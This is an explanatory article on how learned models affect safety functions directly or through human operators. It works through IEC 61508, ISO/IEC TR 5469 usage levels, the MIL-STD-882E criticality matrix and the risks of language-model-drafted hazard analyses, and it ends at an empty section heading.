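# Direct and indirect influence of learned models on safety functions: how a human operator changes the assessment of model errors

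## What direct and indirect influence on a safety function mean

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with active safeguards on dangerous equipment, such as an interlock that stops a press, a valve that cuts the fuel to a boiler, or an alarm that sends an operator to a control panel. Engineers first built these safeguards from relays and switches, then from software, and some now want to use learned models. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

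A learned model has direct influence on a safety function when its output changes what the equipment does without a person having to act, as when the model is wired to a valve. It has indirect influence when its output affects the equipment only through what a person decides or does, as when the same model is wired to a warning light that an operator watches. The model may be wrong just as often in both cases, and an engineer judging whether the plant is safe enough must decide how much the operator changes the effect of those errors.

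### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Most industries take their vocabulary from IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its definitions also appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the unaltered Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions.

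A chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat is an example of equipment under control, the standard's term for the plant, machine or vehicle that poses the danger. The control system that holds the reactor's temperature and feed at their set-points is separate from this equipment. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in this case is the heat and pressure that the reactor's contents can produce. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm. For this reactor it is a runaway, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

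A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes a typical case for a reactor, in which temperature sensors detect a rise and the system shuts off the inflow of reactants and opens vents to reduce the pressure.

The definition does not require the function to be automatic. It also covers "other risk reduction measures", which include non-technical ones according to ISO/IEC TR 5469. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), an early draft of the standard's definitions, contains a note that describes indirect influence, in which a person could receive information from a programmable device and perform a safety action based on it. An operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve can therefore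 be part of the safety-related system, and a model that drives the alarm can contribute to a safety function without controlling the valve.

The more dangerous the plant would be without the safety function, the more dependable the function has to be. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) describes how the assessor estimates the risk with no safeguard in place and compares it with the risk that society tolerates. The difference is the risk reduction that the safety functions have to provide. Safety integrity is the probability that a safety-related system performs its function satisfactorily under the stated conditions and within a stated period, and IEC 61508 divides it into four safety integrity levels. In the table, a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs the function. The middle column applies to functions that the plant seldom needs, and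 the right-hand column applies to functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

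Besides the numerical target, the integrity level sets the depth of analysis and testing that the standard requires. Fowler stresses an often overlooked note in the standard that an integrity level is not a property of a system or a component. The level comes from the function that a learned model serves, so the same model may have to meet different requirements in different installations.

### Why a model's errors are neither random nor ordinarily systematic

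Random hardware failures, one of the two kinds of failure that IEC 61508 recognises, come from wear and other physical degradation. According to the IEC's 1997 draft, equipment fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times because many degradation mechanisms work at different speeds in many components. Engineers can estimate these rates with reasonable accuracy.

A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it. For example, if a programmer types the wrong trip temperature, the program will fail every time the reactor passes through the same conditions, even if the computer is replaced with an identical one. According to the same draft, such failures cannot be accurately quantified because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Standards bodies therefore rely mainly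 on rigour for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that civil aviation does the same. Aircraft developers give hardware a numerical reliability target, but for software they scale the rigour of the development process to the severity of a failure.

A learned model's errors look systematic at first. Pai observes that a model that no longer learns in service is deterministic, so an input that once produced a wrong response will always produce the same wrong response. Nearby inputs tend to produce wrong responses too. Braband and Schäbe (2020) note in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that if a model that sorts data points into two classes misclassifies one point near the boundary, it will also misclassify a set of points around it. If the reactor's model overlooks a runaway that begins with a partly blocked coolant line,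 it will probably overlook the next one that begins that way, and taking the readings again a second later is unlikely to help.

Errors in learned models are harder to trace to a cause than failures in ordinary software, which an engineer can trace to a departure from the specification or a gap in it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that training data take the place of a detailed specification in learned models, because writing down the correct output for every possible input is infeasible in all but trivial applications. A tester can compare the model with labelled examples but not with a complete set of rules. There is also no faulty line of code to correct. Extra training data can fix one error but, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, can also disturb the behaviour that protected against a different risk. Burton also distinguishes these errors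 from malfunctions, since the computer works and the code runs as intended. The output is wrong because the model has limits that certain inputs reveal.

Yet a deterministic model can have an error probability. Pai defines it as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $\Pr_X(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ turns up, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model $f$ gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In words: add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model errs. All the chance in this formula lies in which inputs turn up. Move the model to a plant where difficult inputs are more common and its error rate rises, although nothing inside it has changed. In complex settings nobody knows the distribution of inputs exactly, so any measured failure rate, Burton cautions, only approximates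 the rate in operation.

Specialists disagree about what such a rate is useful for. Braband and Schäbe would give the model part of a safety function's allowance for dangerous random failures, because the model's behaviour can be predicted only statistically. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise treats learned models as stochastic and so subject to random errors. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this approach. It argues that software failures are systematic, that measuring them as random failures is technically infeasible, and that attempting to do so does nothing to uncover the design problems behind them.

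Pai's formula removes some of this disagreement, since it yields a rate without requiring the assumption that the model itself behaves randomly. But the objection still applies to anyone who treats errors as independent, because errors that depend on particular conditions will cluster whenever those conditions persist.

### Misses, false alarms and wrong recommendations

An error rate also does not show what kind of error the model makes. Fowler distinguishes two ways a safety function can fail. It can fail to operate, which leaves some of the plant's existing danger in place. Or it can operate corruptly, meaning at the wrong time, under the wrong conditions or in the wrong way, which adds a new danger.

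A learned model's errors divide in a similar way. In a miss, the hazardous condition is present but the model gives no warning, for example during a runaway reaction, so the original danger is not reduced. In a false alarm, the model gives a warning when the hazardous condition is absent. The only loss may be a batch, though in some plants an abrupt shutdown has hazards of its own. A wrong recommendation is one that would cause or worsen a hazard, such as raising the feed rate when the cooling is already near its limit. Anyone who follows it brings about the event that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

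The mix of errors depends on the model's task. For example, a model that only raises alarms cannot make a wrong recommendation. A developer can usually reduce misses by making the model more sensitive, but this increases false alarms, so two models with the same overall accuracy may pose very different risks.

### One model in four arrangements

In the reactor example, suppose engineers have fitted a model to records of past batches. The model uses temperature, pressure and flow readings to estimate whether a runaway is beginning and which set-points would prevent one. The plant's owner could install it in four ways.

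- **A.** The model shuts the reactor down itself. No person has to act.
- **B.** The model raises an alarm, and an operator must then shut the reactor down. The operator has no other source of information that would reveal the runaway in time.
- **C.** The model raises an alarm for the operator as in B, but an independent conventional shutdown stands behind the operator, with its own temperature sensor and a fixed trip limit.
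- **D.** The model proposes changes to the set-points, and the control system carries them out only after an operator has approved them.

The model's influence on the safety function is direct in arrangement A and indirect in the other three. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a related distinction in its "usage levels", which depend partly on whether automated decision-making is possible.

Real equipment can combine the two forms of influence. Pai analyses an aircraft emergency braking system in which a neural network searches camera images for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. After the system confirms a sign, its controller can alert the crew or activate the brakes. Both actions depend on the same detections, so if the network fails to detect a sign, the system neither alerts the crew to it nor brakes for it.

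If all four arrangements use the same model, with the same error rate and errors on the same inputs, what should change in the assessment?

### Two opposed answers

One view is that a person between the model and the safety function lowers the demands on the model. Braband and Schäbe write that assistance systems need "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system", where SIL is the safety integrity level. They reason that the level depends mainly on the consequence of a failure and on whether anything else can mitigate it, and a person who can override the system counts as such a mitigation. They add that a hazard and risk analysis has to confirm this in every case. The same reasoning applies to the aircraft system. Its safety assessment, which Pai takes from earlier work, rates loss of the crew alert as minor because the pilots are already looking out for the signs and the alert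 is only an added layer of protection.

There are good reasons to count people as safeguards. Fowler criticises politicians and car makers who infer that automation will make roads safer from the share of road accidents that involve human error. That share leaves out the many accidents that drivers prevent. An assessment that gave operators no credit on principle would make a similar mistake.

The opposing answer is that an assessment should not credit the operator with reducing risk until someone has shown that operators catch this model's errors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 partly supports this, stating that a human who oversees a system sometimes does not reduce the risk to a suitable level and can introduce additional risks. In its example, an automated car is rightly driving cautiously because there is black ice on the road, and a driver who does not know about the ice and cannot understand the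 caution creates a danger by taking the wheel.

According to a note in IEC 61508 that Fowler quotes, a person may form part of a safety-related system, but the standard does not consider human-factor requirements in detail. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is due to close on 13 November 2026. This edition clarifies how human factors and AI fall within its scope, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers users to outside guidance.

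Much of the disagreement concerns Braband and Schäbe's condition that a human can *always* override. The pilots can see the sign through the windscreen whether or not the alert sounds, but the operator in arrangement B has no such view. When the model misses a runaway, no alarm sounds, and the operator has a working shutdown button but no reason to press it. For that error, B is no safer than A, however skilled the operator. The operator in D at least sees a proposed set-point on a screen and can refuse it, though refusing takes time and some independent idea of what the set-point should be.

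## Tracing how a model's output reaches the hazard

Arrangements B and D differ in what the operator can see of the model's errors. An assessor can find such differences before estimating any probabilities, by following the output to the hazard and answering five questions in order:

1. Who or what consumes the output?
2. What happens if the output is wrong, late or silent?
3. Must a person act, and within what time?
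4. Has that person another source of the same information?
5. Does another safeguard work without the person?

Following this order saves work because if the output controls a valve directly, nobody has to act on it, and there is no need to assess what an operator might have known.

### The questions applied to a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. The danger is a leak into the enclosed space around the tank connections. An emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves and stops the pumps when the hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, 4% in air. Shutdowns are costly and disruptive, so the proposal adds a learned forecast that lets operators act earlier.

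Once any sensor reads above 0.9% hydrogen, a group of small neural networks uses the next ten seconds of readings to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then forecasts the concentration at any point in the space. Operators in a remote control room see the forecast as a map with confidence bounds, and it does not directly control any valve.

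After the ten seconds, the system keeps the same estimate of the leak rate for the rest of the leak. If the hole widens later, the forecast will be too low and give operators a reason to wait. In tests, the predicted concentration was off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, which is large relative to a limit of 4%. But the test readings went as high as 31%, so the error near the limit may be smaller. The forecast can also come too late, since a fast leak could trip the shutdown before the ten seconds are up, and there will be no forecast if the gas reaches no sensor.

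Whether a person must act depends on which event the assessor is considering. Someone must act to avoid a shutdown, but not to avoid an explosion, provided the shutdown works. The person needs time to notice the output, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and the plant then needs time to respond. If the total is longer than the time left before the event when the output arrives, the assessor should trace the path as though nobody were there.

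The sensor readings and camera pictures in the control room give operators only a limited check on the forecast. The cameras will not show hydrogen, because it is colourless. The readings come from the same sensors as the forecast, so a sensor that reads low misleads the operator through both. The emergency shutdown works without the operator, but in this design it takes the same inputs as the forecast. Its separate logic protects it from errors in the model, but not from a faulty sensor that feeds both.

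### Five routes

The answers sort most installations into five routes. The names are working labels and do not come from a standard.

| Route | What the answers look like | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Equipment consumes the output and nobody has to act | Arrangement A |
| Approval | The model proposes an action, and a person must accept it before the equipment carries it out | Arrangement D |
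| Alarm | The model alerts a person, who must then act to prevent harm | Arrangement B |
| Advice | The model informs a person who has other sources, and another safeguard also stands against the hazard | Nearest fit for arrangement C if the operator gets no credit |
| Filtering | The model decides which cases or data a person sees at all | None |

Arrangement C is hard to classify because its operator has no second source of information, but an independent shutdown backs up the alarm. The classification depends on operator credit, the risk reduction that an assessment attributes to a person's intervention. If the plant's owner counts the operator's response towards the risk reduction the reactor needs, the plant relies on the alarm and C belongs on the alarm route. If the shutdown provides all of the required reduction by itself, C is closer to advice. The owner has to choose before anyone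 does the calculation, because if the safety figures depend on the alarm, its testing cannot be judged as though the alarm were only a convenience.

### Where tracing goes wrong

A model that filters what an operator sees has a direct influence on the cases it removes, though it is easy to mistake for a model that only gives advice. Suppose the reactor's control room receives so many alarms that the owner adds a model to suppress the unimportant ones. An operator still handles every alarm that appears, so a diagram of the system would show a person between the model and the plant. But no operator sees the suppressed alarms, and observing how well operators respond to the remaining ones reveals nothing about the model's influence on those it suppressed. The same is true of a screening programme in which a model selects the scans that a doctor reads.

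It is also a mistake to overlook defaults. A supplier might later change arrangement D so that a proposed set-point takes effect after a minute unless the operator refuses it. The screen would look almost the same, with the same two buttons, but the model would now be on the control route. A simple test is whether the equipment carries out the model's proposal when the operator has left the room. If it does, the operator can cancel the action but is not required to approve it.

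One output may also reach the hazard by several routes. In the aircraft that Pai analyses, the same detection can alert the crew and apply the brakes. In the reactor, an estimate of the runaway risk might trigger the alarm, appear on a trend display and adjust the feed rate. An assessor who looks only at the display will classify the estimate as advice and miss its direct effect on the feed rate. The assessor needs to trace each use separately and then compare the traces, because the operator cannot use the display as an independent check on an alarm that comes from the same estimate.

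### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, has its own lettered scale for how closely a model is connected to a safety function. These letters are unrelated to those of the four reactor arrangements.

| Usage level | Where the model stands | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Arrangement A |
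| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics | Arrangement B, and C if the operator gets credit |
| B1 | Only in the development of the system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | None |
| B2 | Only in the development of the system, without automated decisions | None |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Arrangement D, and C if the operator gets no credit |
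| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation to have no impact on it | None |

The model in arrangement A shuts the reactor down, so it belongs at level A1. In B, the model helps keep the reactor safe, but the operator makes the decision. This suggests level A2 for B, and also for C if the assessment relies on the operator's response to the alarm. Otherwise, the alarm in C only reduces how often the conventional shutdown has to act.

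Arrangement D belongs at level C if the reactor has a separate shutdown, because the set-points determine how often the reactor needs it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as its example of level C. Suppose the shutdown fails on 1 demand in 100. If the reactor needs it once in ten years, an unchecked runaway will occur about once in 1,000 years. If operators approve poor set-points and the reactor needs the shutdown once a year, a runaway will occur about once in 100 years, even though the shutdown is just as reliable.

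According to a note in the technical report, level C covers techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk. If one runaway in 100 years is too many, the model's failure in arrangement D is critical, so level C is hard to defend. It is even harder to defend if the reactor has no separate shutdown, because the operator's refusal is then the only protection against a bad set-point.

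The second axis of the scheme classifies the technology. Class I covers models that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. These can include a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer chose, or a learned model whose parameters engineers can extract and verify. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no known methods achieve that reduction. The program libraries that a neural network runs on may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

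Level and class together determine which of three results applies. Existing standards apply to class I models at every level and to all models at level D. At levels A1 to C, a class II model needs what the table calls an "appropriate set of requirements", and a class III model has no known route to acceptance. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D.

The choice between levels C and D therefore matters, and the hydrogen forecast is close to the border. Flehmig and colleagues choose level D because the emergency shutdown is independent of the forecast. This is fair if "no impact on the safety function" means only that the model cannot interfere with the shutdown's operation. But the forecast is meant to let operators avoid shutdowns, so it changes the demand rate, as in the technical report's own example of level C. A forecast that is too low could raise that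 rate.

Level C fits the forecast better. Moving the forecast there would mean the model could no longer update itself in service, an option that Flehmig and colleagues count among the attractions of level D. At level C, existing standards alone would also not be enough unless the model qualified as class I.

### What the levels leave open

ISO/IEC TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example of a classification. The technical report sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot cite a usage level as proof of compliance. Some existing standards forbid AI in safety functions outright.

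The level alone also does not determine what the developer has to do. For class II technology, the table has the same entry at A1, A2, B1, B2 and C. According to a footnote, developers establish the appropriate set of requirements for each level from existing safety concepts and a review of the literature, so a model that trips the reactor may well face stricter requirements than one that proposes set-points. The developer and the assessor decide how much stricter. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, goes further by tying the rigour of software work to the software's degree of control.

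The border between A1 and A2 has a different weakness. It depends on whether the model can make an automated decision, which is useful for false alarms because the operator in arrangement B can look into the alarm before stopping the batch. It makes no difference for misses, because nobody checks the model's output when there is no alarm. A note in the technical report allows a diagnostic function to be evaluated differently depending on whether it is critical to safety or one minor contributor among many. An assessor could use this note to treat arrangement B as strictly as arrangement A for misses.

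The technical report has no separate level for people who approve a model's proposals. Its discussion of automation describes a human "supervisor" whose task is to intervene in critical situations or acknowledge the system's decisions. It also describes adding a simulation that shows the supervisor the likely outcome of each decision. The simulation would be at level C or D, so its output also needs to be traced. If it shares the first model's data or assumptions, it may make a bad set-point look acceptable.

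Engineers have the least guidance for models that only inform people. IEC 61508 recognises three steps of risk reduction, in order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the second step and has no method for AI in the other two. Whether a control-room display counts as information for end users is debatable, since that step might cover only manuals and warning labels. If the assessment credits the operator with reducing risk, the display supports a safety function and the technical report's methods apply. Otherwise, the report gives no guidance on how good the model's advice has to be.

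### The successor specification

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the 2024 report. The German standards body DIN lists part 1 as requirements and part 2 as guidance, and part 3 will contain examples of application. Voting and comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). Flehmig and colleagues still called the specification a committee draft in October 2026.

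It is unclear whether the usage levels will survive. In a notice for a June 2026 webinar, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore promised to cover changes since 2025 and concepts abbreviated SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP, which it did not spell out. AUL could stand for "AI usage level", but that is a guess, and the notice does not indicate whether the six levels have changed. Anyone who classifies a model now should record that the level comes from the 2024 report, along with the answers to the five questions, because those answers will still hold if the letters change.

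The scope listed by BSI, the British standards body, covers AI used within a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. The 2024 report covers much the same topics, so there may well still be no method for models that only inform people.

### Models that help engineers find the hazards

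The last item in that scope is the least direct route from a model to a hazard. The model never runs at the plant, and its output reaches the equipment only through the engineers' design. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) examines the use of language models to draft hazard analyses, from which engineers derive safety functions. If the draft for the reactor omits a toxic release through the vents, and no reviewer adds it, nobody will specify a safeguard against it. A shutdown that measures only temperature will not help, however reliable it is. Usage level B2 is probably the nearest fit, since the model works only in development and makes no decisions in the finished function.

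One study that Siddique cites found that 64% of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. Another found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Reviewers can remove wrong entries from a model's draft, but Siddique is concerned about the hazards missing from it. He argues that reading the draft makes people less likely to think of them.

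He gives four reasons. The draft's categories frame what the reviewer regards as a possible failure. Checking the listed items takes up effort that could have gone into looking for others. A reviewer who does think of a new hazard may drop it because the model did not mention it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the time for the analysis. Siddique turns these into a formula for the expected share of safety issues that the model and its reviewers find between them:

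$$E[Q] = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\left[1-(1-\alpha\,\beta\,\eta\,\gamma\,q_h)^k\right]$$

Here $q_{AI}$ is the share that the model finds alone, $q_h$ is the share that a person finds alone, and $k$ is the number of reviewers. The other four symbols are the fractions of a reviewer's ability that remain after the effects of framing ($\alpha$), checking ($\beta$), self-doubt ($\eta$) and lost time ($\gamma$). Under this formula, the team finds everything the model finds, plus whatever reviewers with reduced ability can add from the rest.

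Siddique sets $q_{AI}$ at 0.65, $q_h$ at 0.85 and the four fractions at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. With these values, a single reviewer finds about 9% of the issues that the model missed, and the model and reviewer together find 68% of all issues. The same person working without the model would have found 85%. Reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone only if the model finds a large enough share of the issues by itself. Siddique puts this break-even share at 74%, but his formula and values give 84%, which is close to the person's 85%.

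Siddique chose these values as plausible and calls for experiments to measure them. The formula probably exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of the effort on searching finds 30% as many hazards. The most obvious hazards usually come to mind first, so a shorter search should lose less than that. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but the mechanism is credible, and checking the draft's entries one by one would not reveal it.

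Changing the order of work avoids much of the problem. If the engineer completes an analysis before asking the model for gaps, the model can only add to the 85% the person achieves alone. Siddique's figure for this arrangement is 90%. He reports 88% when people and the model work separately and combine their results afterwards, but that figure assumes three analysts, while the 68% for reviewing a draft assumes one reviewer. With one analyst, his formula gives 84%, which is far better than reviewing a draft but no better than the person working alone.

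Annex C of the draft of part 1 of the new specification covers the qualification of AI tools. Siddique objects to its approach, which is to class an output as either correct or incorrect and then consider whether people can catch the errors. A plausible list with one hazard missing contains no incorrect entry to catch. Two finished hazard analyses can also look identical even if engineers thought one through independently and only edited a model's draft for the other. To tell them apart, an assessor needs a record of how the work was done, such as a dated list of the hazards the engineers found before they opened the model's draft.

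## Setting severity and rigour when an operator stands in between

Once an assessor has traced a model's output to the hazard, the next step is to decide how much analysis and testing the model needs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 leaves much of that decision to the developer and the assessor. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, has a lookup table for it. The standard applies to defence contracts, but the table is useful elsewhere because it covers software that informs a person as well as software that controls equipment.

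The table depends on how severe the accident could be and how much control the software has over the equipment. It leaves out how often the software fails because, according to the standard, that is difficult to determine. An assessor can therefore use the table without first deciding whether a learned model's error rate is meaningful. The standard's definition of software covers computer data as well as instructions, so a model's fitted parameters count as software.

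### Rating the severity

The standard has four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of its criteria, which include a scale of environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
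| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

A runaway in the reactor could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic in all four arrangements. The operator does not change the severity, because severity means the size of the potential consequences. The assessment accounts for the operator in the second scale, the software's degree of control. An assessor who lowers both the severity and the degree of control because the operator will probably step in has counted the operator twice.

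A model's errors can differ in severity. A false alarm that ruins a batch worth $300,000 is marginal, whereas a miss is catastrophic. Since the same model produces both errors, engineers have to examine it as thoroughly as the miss requires.

### The five software control categories

| Category | What the software does | What protects against its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls equipment | No person or device can be relied on to detect the error and intervene |
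| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | For control, independent safety mechanisms that have time to intervene; for a display, only the operator's predetermined action |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
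| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | Nobody has to act on the information to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant equipment nor provides safety-significant information | Not needed |

Categories 2 and 3 each cover software that commands equipment and software that informs people. Category 2 includes the display because its failure or delay will allow an accident or fail to prevent one. The operator must take a predetermined action when the display indicates the need for it, so if the display is wrong, an operator who follows the procedure correctly will still do the wrong thing.

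An explanatory note in category 2 assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator has just enough time at best. The drafters probably meant the reverse, that the response takes no longer than the time available. If an operator cannot respond in time, category 1 is the safer choice, since nobody can intervene.

### What the matrix demands

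The standard combines the two scales into a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

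Each index has a minimum set of tasks:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 2:** the same, without the analysis of the code.
- **Index 3:** analyse the requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 4:** carry out safety testing only.
- **Index 5:** no safety work, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no effect on safety.

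The first two entries in the catastrophic column matter most for decision support. Software that controls equipment with nobody able to intervene gets index 1, and so does the software behind a display that an operator must act on at once to prevent a catastrophe. Placing an operator between the model and the equipment therefore does not reduce the required work in this case.

The index improves to 2 only if redundant, independent mechanisms also protect against each hazardous condition, and to 3 only if nobody has to act on the information. An operator's presence is not enough for either improvement. An operator makes more difference when the worst outcome is critical, because moving from category 1 to category 2 then changes the index from 1 to 2.

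A low index means that the developer must put more effort into examining the software. It does not mean that the design is unacceptable or that an accident is likely. If the developer of index 1 software leaves out some of the tasks, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The corresponding levels for indexes 2, 3 and 4 are serious, medium and low. The programme manager must then pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone with the authority can accept the risk. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

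The tasks suit conventional software better than learned models. Code analysis is the only task that separates index 1 from index 2, but much of a neural network's code is general-purpose arithmetic, and analysing it will not reveal which runaways the network misses. Analysing the requirements should be more useful if it includes the training data, which partly take the place of a specification. The tests also have to include the conditions in which the model is likely to fail, which a general instruction to test in depth does not identify.

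### Classifying the four reactor arrangements

In arrangement A, the model shuts down the reactor itself and no other safeguard is specified. The model is therefore in category 1, which gives index 1. If the owner added an independent shutdown that had time to act, the model would move to category 2. A runaway would become less likely, but the index would stay at 1 because the hazard is catastrophic.

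Arrangement B closely matches the display in category 2. The operator must respond to the alarm with a predetermined action, and a missed alarm lets the runaway develop. The index is again 1. The owner cannot justify less work on the model by pointing out that only the operator can press the shutdown button.

For arrangement C, the index depends on whether the owner takes operator credit. With credit, the cautious choice is category 2, with index 1. Category 4 does not fit because it covers cases where no operator action is needed, and category 3 does not fit because it calls for several mechanisms and C has only one independent shutdown. Without credit, nobody has to act on the alarm, so the model can go into category 4, with index 3.

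Arrangement D could qualify for category 3 and index 2 if it meets both parts of the category's definition. It meets the first because the operator must complete the model's command by approving it. The second requires redundant, independent mechanisms, such as a fixed limit that rejects dangerous set-points and a conventional shutdown with its own sensor, to protect against each hazardous condition. If the operator's refusal is the only protection, the model belongs in category 2 at best, and its index is 1.

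| Arrangement | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A: automatic shutdown by the model | 1 | 1 |
| B: alarm, operator must act | 2 | 1 |
| C: alarm with independent shutdown, operator credited | 2 | 1 |
| C: alarm with independent shutdown, operator not credited | 4 | 3 |
| D: approval by the operator only | 2 at best | 1 |
| D: approval plus several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |

### Can "safety-related" information concern a catastrophe?

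The index of 3 for arrangement C depends on an ambiguous phrase. Category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature". The standard uses "safety-related" only for marginal or negligible consequences and "safety-critical" for catastrophic or critical ones, although in everyday use "safety-related" could mean anything connected with safety. Under the standard's definitions, information about a catastrophic hazard could never belong in category 4, so the matrix entry for category 4 in the catastrophic column would never apply.

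Category 3 refers to information "of a safety-critical nature", which supports the strict reading because the difference in terms between categories 3 and 4 seems deliberate. On this reading, an alarm about a possible runaway does not qualify for category 4 even if nobody has to act on it. One independent shutdown is also too few for category 3, so the alarm in C would be in category 2, with index 1.

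The matrix supports the looser reading because it contains an index for category 4 combined with catastrophic severity. An example in an appendix also supports it, describing a software defect that "influences" a catastrophic accident while three independent safeguards remain. The drafters evidently thought that software could influence a catastrophe without controlling it.

The looser reading fits the whole table better, but it is easy to abuse. A supplier can call almost any display "influential", because a person always makes the final decision. An assessor should accept category 4 for a catastrophic hazard only if the supplier can show that the plant is safe enough when the operator ignores the display. The standard also allows a programme to use a tailored matrix with formal approval, with guidance that it should require at least as much work as the original. A programme could use this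 option to settle the meaning of category 4 before the supplier classifies anything.

### Where warnings rank among the safeguards

The classification determines how much work the software needs, but the standard also ranks the possible safeguards, from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design to make the accident less severe or less likely.
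3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that interrupts the sequence leading to the accident.
4. Provide warning devices.
5. Provide signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers should move down the list only when the higher options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. The alarm in arrangement B is a warning device, and training the operator to respond to it falls under the last option. Arrangement C shows that an independent shutdown is feasible for this reactor, so the owner would need a good reason to leave it out of B. The standard also advises against using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment as the only way to reduce a catastrophic or critical risk. Training and warnings cannot justify rating a hazard as eliminated.

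An optional appendix gives more credit for operator action. It suggests rating a software defect by the number of independent interlocks or human actions, counted equally, that could still prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with none left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

In arrangement B, a miss creates a high risk rather than a serious one, because no safeguard remains. The operator can still press the button, but does not count as a safeguard without an alarm to prompt them. In D, the operator can count as one remaining safeguard against a bad set-point only if there is some independent way to recognise that it is bad. The appendix has no test for this, so the assessor should ask what would prompt each human action once the model has failed.

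The order of precedence and the matrix come from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), stored in June 2026, lists the amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version and shows no revision F. DeLuca's (2024) presentation on the standard's future reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the group recommended a revision and it received approval, the US Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then decide on a revision G. A contractor should check the category wording in Change 1 before relying on a borderline classification.

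### Why misleading information can be worse than none

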